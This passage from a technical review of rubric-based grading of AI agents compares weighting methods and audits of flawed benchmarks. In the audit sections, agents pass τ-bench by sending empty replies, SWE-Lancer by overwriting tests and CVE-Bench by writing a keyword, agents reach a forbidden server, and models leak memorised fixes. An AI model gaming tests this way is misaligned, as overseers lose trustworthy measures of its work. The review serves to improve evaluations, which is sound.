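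Weights matter only for pairs in which each answer meets a criterion that the other misses, which limits how much even ideal weights can improve these results.

### The competing methods

Equal weights are the simplest choice and the usual baseline. Experts can set the weights, as they did for PRBench and the bankers' benchmark, but their time is expensive, so many teams ask a language model for numbers or levels of importance instead. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model label each criterion, then converted the labels to numbers by hand: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. On that scale, missing one essential criterion lowers the score as much as missing an important one and an optional one.

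*AdaRubric* (Ding, 2026) is one of the few papers to apply model-set weights to real agent runs. A model reads the task, names about five qualities to score and gives each a weight. On WebArena, a benchmark of web errands, the full method's scores correlated at 0.79 with human rankings, against 0.64 for a model judge with no rubric. Ding also removed parts of the method one at a time, but never replaced the model's weights with equal ones on the same qualities, so the improvement could come entirely from better criteria.

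Weights can also come from labelled data. In an early example, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) broke a policy on refusing requests into yes-or-no statements, then used ranked examples to fit a formula for combining the statements.

Some newer methods weight criteria by something other than importance. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) proposes giving less influence to verdicts the judge is unsure of. *MatrixReward* (2026) gives more weight to criteria that distinguish between the answers being scored and less to criteria that duplicate each other, then combines the result with importance weights set in advance.

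### Down-weighting correlated criteria

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, tested a correction for double counting called whitening in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. They estimate a matrix Σ of how strongly the criteria's verdicts correlate, then multiply a list of equal weights by Σ^(−1/2). This reduces double counting but does not remove it. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with equally variable verdicts, two of which correlate at 0.8 while the third is independent. Each of the correlated criteria gets a weight of 1/√1.8, or about 0.75, and the independent one keeps a weight of 1, so the pair's share of the total falls from 67% to 60%. Even if the two were almost perfect duplicates, their share would fall only to 59%, whereas merging them would reduce it to 50%.

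The team compared three weightings of the same criteria on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a dataset of hard questions. With GPT-4o as judge, equal weights chose the better answer in 70.0% of pairs, model-set weights in 72.4% and whitened weights in 73.3%. The last two differ by only about three pairs, but the order was the same on a second dataset and with a second judge, which makes the small advantage more believable.

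The choice of criteria made a much larger difference. Criteria that GPT-4o wrote from the question alone gave 42.9% accuracy, worse than guessing or the 55.6% it achieved with no rubric. When GPT-4o saw sample answers first, its criteria gave 66.8%.

Whitening can go badly wrong when the starting weights are unequal. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that with two criteria weighted a and b, where a is larger, the lighter one gets a negative weight once their correlation exceeds

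2ab / (a² + b²)

When two criteria have weights of 1 and 0.3, whitening makes the second weight negative if the correlation between them exceeds 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the whitened weights are 2.94 and −2.01, so an answer loses credit for meeting the second criterion. In one mathematics experiment, the reward with the lower weight was for correct formatting, and training reduced that reward from 0.67 to 0.13.

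### Pairwise comparison, step by step

In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) developed importance-aware criteria weighting. They assume that a language model is unreliable at assigning numerical weights to a whole list of criteria but can identify which of two criteria matters more. The mathematics comes from the analytic hierarchy process, a method Thomas Saaty published in 1977 for turning pairwise comparisons into weights. Saaty's method grades each comparison on a scale, which *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) gives as 1 for equal importance, 3 for weak and 5 for strong. Yang and colleagues ask only which criterion wins and use one fixed ratio, α, for every win.

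An earlier attempt, *AHP-Powered LLM Reasoning for Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Open-Ended Responses* (2024), did not compare the importance of the criteria because models tended to rate them as "almost the same".

Three criteria from the refund task in the first section serve as an example: the correct amount, the identity check and the polite closing. The model sees the user's request and the full rubric, but no answers. It compares each pair of criteria twice, in opposite orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. A criterion wins only if both comparisons favour it, and otherwise the pair is a tie. Suppose the amount beats both other criteria, the identity check beats the closing, and α is 2. Each cell below gives the importance of the row relative to the column.

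| | Amount | Identity | Closing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1 | 2 | 2 | 49% |
| Identity | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 31% |
| Closing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 20% |

Mathematicians call the matrix reciprocal because each cell is 1 divided by its mirror image. The weights are its principal eigenvector, the list of positive numbers w for which

Aw = λw

Here A is the matrix and λ is its largest eigenvalue. Multiplying the matrix by the weights gives the same weights scaled up by λ. With three criteria, a quicker way to find the weights is to multiply the numbers in each row, take the cube root of each product, and divide each root by their sum. The cube roots are 1.59, 1 and 0.63, which give weights of 49%, 31% and 20%.

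The next step checks whether the comparisons fit together. If the amount is worth twice the identity check, and the identity check twice the closing, then the amount should be worth four times the closing. The matrix says two. Saaty's consistency index measures the misfit for K criteria:

CI = (λ − K) / (K − 1)

In the example λ is 3.054, so the index is 0.027. If the model had instead rated the closing above the amount, its comparisons would have been circular, and λ would be 3.5, the index 0.25, and all three weights one third. Yang and colleagues divide the index by its average for random matrices of the same size. If the result exceeds a threshold, τ, the model is given its earlier answers and reasons and compares every pair again. The new matrix replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

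Under that rule, a flatter ranking can count as an improvement even if the first one was right. For example, if the model decided on its second attempt that the identity check and the closing were tied, the index would fall to zero and the weights would become 50%, 25% and 25%. The instructions tell the model not to change a judgement merely to remove a conflict, but with a single fixed ratio, any ranking with three or more levels looks somewhat inconsistent.

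The fixed ratio also limits how much an essential criterion can count. Every weight is less than α² times any other, so when α is 2, any four other criteria together outweigh the most important one. Yang and colleagues motivate their method with an example in which a wrong answer about the capital of France beats a right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. If those were the only three criteria and the two style criteria tied with each other, a ratio of 2 would produce a draw, and a gate that fails any wrong answer would be a simpler way to rank the right one first.

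### Results on six datasets

The team gave every method the same criteria and verdicts so that only the weights differed. GPT-4.1 set the weights and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged the answers. RubricBench and ResearchQA came with their own rubrics, and a model wrote the criteria for the other four datasets. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, counting each tie as half.

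| Dataset | Equal | Numbers from a model | Levels from a model | Whitened | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.604 | 0.610 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.763 | 0.772 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.816 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
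| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.762 |

Pairwise comparison came first on all six datasets. It beat equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points and the best rival on each dataset by 0.2 to 1.3 points. Yang and colleagues chose α and τ separately for each dataset. If they chose them using the same pairs they report results for, the results slightly overstate the method's performance. The lead over equal weights probably doesn't depend on this, because it held at every ratio of 2 or more that they tried, but the narrow leads over rivals are less certain.

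Part of the gain may come from the instructions rather than the comparisons. In the prompt, the team tells the model that a criterion tied to an explicit request "outranks generic quality", and that duplicates and vague criteria matter less. This policy was the team's choice, and it suits the dataset on precise instructions, where the gain was largest. When the team asked for all the comparisons in a single query instead of one by one, accuracy on that dataset was still 0.755, so most of the gain there did not need separate comparisons. On JudgeBench, the single query scored 0.758, slightly below equal weights, so the gain there did need them.

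The choice of judge model affected accuracy far more than the weights did. With equal weights on JudgeBench, accuracy ranged from 0.589 with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge to 0.802 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. A developer with a limited budget would do better to improve the judge before the weights.

These datasets consist mostly of single answers to single prompts, not agent runs. The method would also need many more queries for longer rubrics. Each round takes K(K − 1) queries for K criteria, or 90 for ten. The bankers' rubrics average 150 criteria, which would require 22,350 queries per task. Comparing only the six broad categories would take 30.

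### Weights as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a rubric scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The weights therefore influence what the model learns as well as how it ranks, so the weaknesses of a weighted sum can shape the trained model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns that meeting easy criteria can compensate for missing a critical one, and *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) warns that the sum ignores dependencies between criteria.

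The
 way a formula handles penalties also affects scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts points for faults and divides by the positive points alone. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) awards points for each fault avoided and divides by all the points. If a rubric has 10 points for good qualities and 5 for one fault, a blank answer that avoids the fault scores 0% under the first formula and 33% under the second.

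Evidence that importance weights help in training is mixed. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The model scored 37.2% when trained using rubrics with importance labels, 38.8% without the labels, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. They call the effect of the weights minimal. Having more criteria seems to have helped more than weighting them, which is consistent with Dawes's findings.

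Yang and colleagues found a clearer benefit. They trained three small Qwen models with rewards that differed only in their weights, then compared the models' answers with reference answers on AlpacaEval, with a correction for answer length.

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Whitened | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 20.4% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
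| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 45.8% | 46.4% |

Pairwise weights beat equal weights on every measure in the study, though averaging a model's repeated weightings did slightly better than pairwise weights in one case. The team reports one result per method and doesn't estimate how much results would vary across repeated training runs. GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged the trained models, so some of the gain could reflect its own biases.

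Whitening did less well in the test closest to agent work, in which Olaleye and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools. With three rewards, whitening raised the average training reward by 3.8%, and the reward was higher in all seven repetitions. This did not improve accuracy on new tasks, which was slightly lower, a difference that chance could explain. With four rewards, accuracy was 0.03 lower in the two repetitions tested. The researchers had also changed how they standardized the rewards, so whitening alone may not explain these results.

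### When the judge's scores are uneven

All these methods are meant to find the right weights, but a weight's effect can also depend on the judge. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that give each criterion a continuous score, calculated from how much more probable "yes" is than "no" as the model's output. They define a criterion's gain, Δ, as the difference between its average score for answers that actually meet it and its average score for answers that don't. The criterion's influence on the total is then its weight times its gain, w × Δ. If the gain is 32 for naming sources and 16 for sound reasoning, equal weights make naming sources count twice as much. This influence is separate from effective weight, which depends on how much the answers differ.

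The difference between two answers' total scores splits exactly into three parts:

difference = base signal + imbalance + residual

The base signal is what the score difference between two answers would be if every criterion had the average gap. The imbalance is the effect of unequal gaps, and the residual is the remaining noise in individual scores. Suppose four equally weighted criteria have gaps of 32, 12, 16 and 20, which average 20. Answer A meets only the second and third, and answer B meets only the first. A meets one more criterion than B, so its base signal is 20/4, or +5. The imbalance is (12 + 16 − 32 − 20)/4, or −6. Without noise, A scores 1 point lower than B although it meets more criteria.

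Imbalance can also help when the better answer happens to meet the criteria with large gaps. With the small model Mistral-7B as judge on the labelled dataset PointRubric, the raw scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better answer and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

Fan and colleagues found that rankings got worse when they rescaled each criterion so that its average score was 0 when unmet and 1 when met. They used the true labels to do this, which a real evaluator would not have. The share of groups of answers ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% with Mistral-7B and from 84.9% to 79.1% with the stronger Qwen3.6-27B. On a second dataset, Qwen's figure fell from 37.0% to 22.0%. Rankings got worse because rescaling also divides the noise by the gap between the two averages. If two criteria have equally noisy scores and gaps of 32 and 4,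 the second one's noise becomes eight times as large as the first's. A small gap often means the judge's scores barely distinguish answers that meet the criterion from those that don't, so the criterion probably should count for less.

The team's own remedy limits extreme scores instead. It sorts a group's scores into a low and a high cluster, then cuts off everything below the low cluster's median or above the high cluster's median. With equal weights throughout, this raised Mistral's result from 75.3% to 77.2%. When used in training, it produced a model that scored 52.2 on a writing test, averaged over three repetitions, compared with 45.8 with raw scores and 43.3 before training.

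Agent rubrics mostly use yes-or-no verdicts. For these, the gap is the judge's pass rate on met criteria minus its pass rate on unmet ones. The bankers' judge passed about 93% of met criteria and 19% of unmet ones, a gap of 0.74. If the gap were the same for every criterion, it would not affect the ranking. But if a judge checks a file name more reliably than an argument, the file name gets extra weight.

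Fan and colleagues then compared PointRubric's official weights, 3 for hard requirements and 1 for soft ones, with equal weights. They tested ten settings, combining two judges with five ways of processing the scores. The official weights did better in four settings, worse in four and the same in two. Where the results differed, the differences were small, between two and nine groups out of roughly 520. The official weights helped with both judges when the verdicts were plain yes-or-no.

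The test took the correct ranking from the official weighted total, calculated from the true labels. With a perfect judge, the official weights would have reproduced that ranking exactly, so it is more surprising that equal weights sometimes came closer to it than the official weights did. This happened because the judges' errors distorted the intended weights.

A small network trained on labelled examples did better than equal weights in nine of the ten settings. It received the judge's scores as well as the hard and soft labels, so its weights could correct for the judge's biases. Such weights may work well with one judge without reflecting how much each criterion matters to anyone.

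### What "better weights" means

In the main experiments of Fan and colleagues, the better answer is the one that meets more criteria, so equal weights are correct by definition. These experiments test only how to recover that count from an unreliable judge. The experiment with official weights replaces the count with a total based on weights that the rubric's writers chose. Neither kind of experiment can show whether a hard requirement deserves three times the weight of a soft one.

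Preference labels come from outside the rubric, but they measure different things. JudgeBench's labels reflect whether an answer is correct, ResearchQA's record which answer people preferred, and the labels for precise instructions reflect whether the answer obeyed stated limits. Weights that predict one kind of label may not predict another. People comparing outputs can also miss what matters. The bankers, for example, failed to check for working formulas, so weights fitted to their choices would undervalue formulas.

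A fairer test for agents would keep the criteria and verdicts fixed, change only the weights, and compare the resulting scores with ratings from people who needed the work and had used it. The bankers' benchmark already has 172 ratings made without the rubric. Its developers used them to choose a pass mark and could also use them to compare weightings. But with so few ratings, and bankers who often disagreed, an improvement of two or three points would be hard to detect.

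## Audits that found faulty criteria and weights

Better weights do not help if the criteria reward the wrong thing. Several teams have therefore audited the rubrics and tests. Some looked for ways an agent could pass without doing the task, and others planted faults in sound rubrics to see whether a checking method would find them.

### A pass for doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist after studying 17 widely used benchmarks. Most of these score agents with automatic tests, which can be faulty in the same ways as rubric criteria. The checklist covers two kinds of validity. A benchmark has outcome validity if a pass means that the agent really completed the task. It has task validity if an agent can complete the task when, and only when, it has the skill being tested.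 The checklist also covers reporting, such as whether developers disclose known weaknesses. Of the ten benchmarks the team assessed with the checklist, seven had faults in outcome validity, seven had faults in task validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

The best-known fault was in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The evaluator passed a run on these tasks if the airline's database was unchanged at the end, so an agent that sent only empty replies passed them all. That agent scored 38% on the airline tasks overall, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. An unchanged database is the right outcome when an agent has read the rules and refused, but the benchmark also needed a criterion that the agent tell the customer it was refusing, or a gate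 that gives idle agents a zero, like those in *Anchor*.

| Benchmark | Fault | Reported effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Empty replies pass when the agent should refuse | 38% too high |
| SWE-Lancer | An agent can overwrite the tests | 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31% too high |
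| WebArena | Text matching ignores irrelevant additions, and the judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28% too low |

Zhu and colleagues report relative errors of up to 100%. The maximum applies to cases like the idle airline agent, where none of the reported score reflects ability. An ordinary agent's score may be much more accurate, because most agents do not try to overwrite the tests.

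The team also cites work showing that SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, had too few tests. Agents could pass with an incorrect repair on 5.2% of its tasks, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. One of its checks counted an attack as successful if the command SLEEP appeared in the database log, even if the command never ran, so an agent could pass by writing it anywhere in a query. This inflated results by 32.5 percentage points. The team also noticed that agents consistently passed another check, and found that the agents could reach a forbidden server through the test network. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

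### Repairs since 2025

τ-bench had other faults besides the free pass. *SABER* (2025) reports contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks and retail instructions such as "pay with the credit card" for customers with several cards. Its research team corrected both sets of tasks and released them as τ-Bench Verified.

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, also builds customer-service agents. The next release, described in Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, adopted many outside corrections, especially from an audit at Amazon. The project page, Sierra's *τ-Bench*, reports more than 75 task fixes, which include removing wrong expected actions, clarifying instructions and correcting impossible constraints. Neither summary mentions that empty replies can pass, so it would be useful to run an idle agent first and report its score.

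Other evaluators removed the faulty tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline set, part of a university leaderboard for agents, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, and the leaderboard also offers a clean set of the other 26. Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* reports accuracies of 32.0% to 58.8% for the nine agents ranked highest for robustness on the original set. Its *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 44.6% to 83.1% for the top nine on the clean set. The two groups may contain different agents, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Removing tasks also changes what the benchmark covers, and the removed tasks may have been harder even without their faults.

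The Terminal-Bench (2026) team repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in its benchmark of command-line work. Nine tasks downloaded software or data that had changed since release. Eight gave the agent too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that contradicted the tests, such as a task that specified a PostgreSQL query but whose tests were written for Spark SQL. The largest improvement after the repairs was 12.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

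Some developers now apply the checklist to their own benchmarks. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports the lack of a human baseline as its main gap. This disclosure is useful, though a team is less likely than an outsider to notice a loophole it created.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix an earlier benchmark. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500. Each problem gives an agent a bug report and the program's code, and the agent's repair must pass every hidden test. In February 2026 the company announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and leaked solutions as the reasons.

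OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests looks for a function named get_annotation, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct repair with a different function name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not request. One bug report describes a single error in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three. The remaining seven had other faults.

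The same faults occur in rubrics. A criterion may allow only one of several valid methods, or require something the user never wanted, like the phantom criteria that Rosset and colleagues found. All-or-nothing scoring makes both faults more damaging, because one bad test is enough to fail a good repair.

The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If an agent without inside knowledge could solve none of them, its maximum score would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress. An agent that had seen the original fixes could score higher by knowing what the tests required. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter from the program's later release notes. The tests required this parameter, but the problem did not specify it.

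To look for more leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem for up to 15 turns each. Each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks.

The company chose problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% figure cannot be extended to the other 362 problems. This choice also made the audit suited to finding tests that reject good repairs, while the research that Zhu and colleagues cite found tests that accept bad ones. The benchmark has both faults, and adjusting every score up or down would not correct them because they affect different agents on different tasks.

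OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks, over SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, still has a page for the older benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, but labels it "Flawed".

### Nine ways a rubric can fail

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 weighted rubrics written by human experts for faults, and defines nine ways a rubric can fail. Half of the rubrics come from GDPval and half from Terminal-Bench. The team works at Snorkel AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. The examples in the table are invented and use the refund task.

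| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Judges can interpret the wording differently | "The reply is suitably warm" |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge lacks the facts to check the criterion | "The refund follows company policy", when the judge has no copy of the policy |
| Non-atomic | One criterion contains several requirements | "Refunds the right amount and logs the case" |
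| Missing criteria | The rubric omits something the task needs | No criterion for the identity check |
| Misaligned | The criterion rewards something outside the task | "Recommends another product" |
| Rigid | The criterion accepts only one of several valid methods | "Logs the case before writing to the customer" |
| Redundant | Two criteria test the same thing | "States the amount" and "Tells the customer how much they will get" |
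| Hackable | An agent can meet the criterion without doing the work | "Mentions the refund policy" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Less important criteria carry too many points | The polite closing outweighs the identity check |

The first three make verdicts less reliable. The other six make the rubric measure the wrong things or weight its criteria wrongly, even if every judge agrees on the verdicts.

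To test whether measurements could identify these faults, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce 720 damaged rubrics, each with one of the first eight faults in the table. GPT-5.5 supplied the ratings for 17 measures, such as how relevant the criteria were to the task. When half of a rubric's criteria were damaged, a simple statistical classifier identified the fault from these measures in 75.0% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 56.7% of cases when it read the rubrics and named the fault directly, and it recognized undamaged rubrics only 18% of the time.

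This comparison favours the classifier, which used the change in each measure between a damaged rubric and its clean original, while Claude saw only one version. A developer checking a new rubric has no clean original, so the classifier would have to use typical values from other rubrics instead and might do worse.

The experiment also shows that a quality measure can mislead. Merging several criteria into one raised the rubric's average relevance rating because the merged criterion covered more of the task. Training a model to write rubrics with high relevance ratings would therefore encourage it to write non-atomic criteria.

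### Ten rubrics with backward weights

The team checked the weights with the content validity ratio (CVR), which C. H. Lawshe published in 1975. Each member of a panel votes on whether a criterion is essential. If the panel has N members,

CVR = (votes for "essential" − N/2) / (N/2)

On a five-member panel, the ratio is 1 if all five members vote "essential", 0.2 if three do, and −1 if none do. The team calls a criterion core if its ratio is above zero, which here takes at least three votes. It then calculates the rank correlation between the ratios and the size of the weights. Suppose a panel votes on the refund criteria, and two authors have each distributed 15 points among those criteria.

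| Criterion | Votes for "essential" | CVR | First author's points | Second author's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds the correct amount | 5 | 1.0 | 5 | 3 |
| Checks the customer's identity | 4 | 0.6 | 4 | 1 |
| Explains the decision | 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Logs the case | 1 | −0.6 | 3 | 5 |
| Closes politely | 0 | −1.0 | 1 | 4 |
| **Rank correlation with CVR** | | | **0.9** | **−0.6** |
| **Share of points on core criteria** | | | **73%** | **40%** |
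| **Score kept after failing the lightest core criterion** | | | **87%** | **93%** |

The second author's weights mostly give more points to criteria that the panel considered less essential. An agent could skip the identity check and still score 93%.

For 12 of the 60 real rubrics, no correlation between the weights and the panel's votes could be calculated because every criterion received the same ratio. In the other 48, the correlation averaged a weak 0.195. It was negative in ten rubrics, and Aich and colleagues describe these as weighting their criteria backwards.

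A negative correlation can be very slight, however. The team's significance test implies that the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.30, which is roughly what chance would produce in rubrics of twelve criteria if the votes were unrelated to the weights. Some of the ten negative correlations may therefore be due to chance, especially if those rubrics are short.

The team calculated that, in the worst case, a run could fail the lightest core criterion in a rubric and keep 95.0% of its score on average. A rubric with 20 equally weighted core criteria would give the same figure, so it may reflect the length of the rubrics rather than a mistake in their weights. Core criteria held 83.5% of the points on average, which suggests that most authors put most of their points where the panel would have.

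### A panel without people

The panel that judged these rubrics consisted entirely of simulated experts. For each task, GPT-5.5 read the instructions and wrote one-line profiles of five relevant specialists, who then voted. For a task about heart care in ambulances, they included a cardiologist, a paramedic and a compliance officer. Aich and colleagues explain this in their methods, but their summary refers only to "an expert panel".

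The ten backward rubrics therefore show a language model disagreeing with the human experts who wrote the weights, and the study cannot show which side was right. Five roles played by one model probably share many of its blind spots, so their votes may add little information beyond a single vote. The model also based its profiles on the instructions alone, while a practitioner may know from experience which mistakes are common and serious.

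Necessity and weight can also differ for good reasons. Every panel would call it essential that an agent deliver a file that opens, but a rubric author might give this 1 point because almost every agent manages it. The same author might give 5 points to an insight that no client strictly needs but that distinguishes excellent work from adequate work. Necessity and weight would then be negatively correlated, but the weights could still be defensible.

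The method takes little effort and helps choose which rubrics to review again. A manageable next step would be to show the ten rubrics, without their original weights, to several practitioners in each occupation. If the practitioners agreed with the model, the finding would be much more serious.

The team's last experiment shows why reviewing the criteria alone is not enough. The researchers moved points from core criteria to others and left the wording unchanged. Only one of the 17 measures changed, and it was the only one that uses the weights. Even the mildest shift in points lowered the rank correlation from 0.19 to −0.52. Some of that fall is built in, since the same simulated panel decided which criteria were core.

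### Comparing a rubric with real attempts

Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue in *RubricCraft* that reading a rubric closely is not enough to validate it. In their hypothetical example, a user asks for a "Total" column on one sheet of a workbook and wants the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric checks that the column exists, the sums are right and no other sheet is modified. An agent that writes formulas gets full marks, but so does one that pastes the totals as fixed numbers, which will be wrong as soon as someone edits the sales figures. A third agent writes formulas but also restyles a heading on another sheet, and its score depends on whether the judge counts that as a modification.

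The team defines four defects by what happens when agents attempt the task. A criterion is unfair if attempts that do what the user asked still fail it. A rubric is incomplete if attempts differ in an important way that no criterion records, as with the formulas and fixed numbers. A criterion is non-discriminating if every attempt meets it or none does. The team treats this only as a reason to review the criterion, which may still belong in the rubric. A criterion is non-checkable if the judge cannot reach a verdict from the available evidence, as with the restyled heading.

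Hasanbeig and colleagues overstate the case when they say that none of these defects is visible from the rubric alone. An accountant would probably ask for formulas before seeing any attempts, and a careful editor would question the word "modified". But comparing attempts makes such problems much easier to notice, and it is the only way to show that a criterion doesn't separate the agents.

RubricCraft automates the comparison. Agents attempt the task, a judge marks each criterion and cites its evidence, another model looks for the four defects, and a separate model edits the rubric. The researchers tested the method on a benchmark of business spreadsheets with reference solutions. To isolate the rubric's effect, they graded the same 242 stored workbooks, all produced by GPT-6 Astra, three times under each of four rubrics. They counted a workbook as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells that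 needed filling or correcting matched the reference.

| Rubric | Mean score | Wrong workbooks passed | Verdicts that changed between gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricCraft, before repair | 84.2 | 32.7% | 6.2% |
| RubricCraft, repaired using one model's attempts | 85.0 | 32.1% | 9.1% |
| RubricCraft, repaired using three models' attempts | 86.0 | 40.6% | 9.5% |
| Simple rubric from the task and input file | 89.6 | 47.3% | 7.4% |

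Repair raised the mean score by 0.8 points with one model's attempts and by 1.8 with three models' attempts. These average gains are small partly because repair changed only about 11% of the rubrics (30 and 29 of 259). The unrepaired rubrics were already much stricter than the simple ones, and their advantage came mostly from how RubricCraft wrote them. The model that wrote them saw how the reference solution differed from the input file, which was an important aid.

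Using three models made the rubrics worse when judged by the reference solutions, because the rubrics passed more of the workbooks that counted as wrong. AI reviewers examined 19 repairs that the team had made only with the more varied attempts, and judged 11 to be improvements, four to be harmful and four neutral. They also found errors in the reference solutions for 11 of the 19 tasks, so some of the workbooks that counted as wrong were probably right.

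Other repairs made the rubrics worse. This method is especially prone to repairs after which a rubric can accept a mistake that all three models made. A correct criterion that every model fails looks much like an unfair one, and AI reviewers may make the same mistake as the models. Any repair that makes a rubric more lenient should therefore need approval from a person who knows the work.

The reference used by the benchmark's own checker can be too rigid. In one task, the user asked the agent to replace fixed numbers with formulas where appropriate. The agent replaced an interest rate of 0.053 with a link to a cell that calculates the same rate. The checker failed the workbook for 46 unwanted changes, including this one, though the agent had made every correction the checker required. The RubricCraft judge gave the workbook full marks because its rubric explicitly allowed equivalent links.

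Making the workbooks' values visible to the judge had a larger effect than the repairs. The submitted workbooks contained formulas but no calculated values. After the team recalculated them in Excel, without changing the criteria, the share of wrong workbooks that passed fell by about 16 to 18 percentage points under the three RubricCraft rubrics.

### A clean and a faulty example for every criterion

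Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, tested a rubric one criterion at a time. Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, has agents build 101 financial workbooks and scores them with a shared list of 129 criteria, 105 to 126 of which apply to each task. Fixed rules check 20 of the criteria, and a model judge checks the other 109.

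For each of those 109 criteria, the team prepared one workbook that clearly met it and another that deliberately violated it, then had the judge grade each workbook three times. The judge was right in 98.2% of 654 verdicts. It reported a violation in 1 of the 327 verdicts on clean workbooks and missed the violation in 11 of the 327 on faulty ones (3.4%). Such a test would expose a criterion that the judge cannot apply, but it doesn't show whether the criterion is worth having.

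The judge missed 11.1% of the violations that human experts found in 12 workbooks produced by agents, about three times the rate at which it missed planted faults. It reported a violation in 1.82% of cases where the experts found none.

Even that low rate of false alarms would make all-or-nothing scoring unworkable with so many criteria. If the errors are independent, a perfect workbook would get through all 109 verdicts without a false alarm only 13.5% of the time (0.9818¹⁰⁹). The team therefore allows a few violations at each of four levels of importance, from one at the highest level to three at the level labelled "important". The final calculations must still be correct. Under this rule, a perfect workbook passes 94.6% of the time. Some faulty workbooks also pass, so the team treats its pass rates as upper limits. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks.

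MBABench-2.0 also reports a weighted score, which has a problem similar to τ-bench's. An agent that returns the input workbook unchanged would score about 50%, because many criteria concern structure or format. Claude Code with Fable 5.1 averaged 90.1 at its highest effort setting, so it earned about 80% of the points above that 50% baseline. Poeltl and colleagues disclose the baseline, and other benchmark developers could easily calculate one for their own benchmarks.

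### Whether judges agree more on heavy criteria

A rubric is more dependable if judges agree on the criteria that carry the most points. In *Autorubric*, a software framework for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared how two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, graded reports by three research agents on 65 questions about AI research. The rubrics had 931 criteria, with weights from 1 to 3.

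| Weight | Share of criteria | Share of points | Kappa, all three agents | Kappa, Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, nice to have | 35% | 20% | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 2, supporting point | 51% | 57% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 3, core finding | 14% | 23% | 0.53 | 0.31 |

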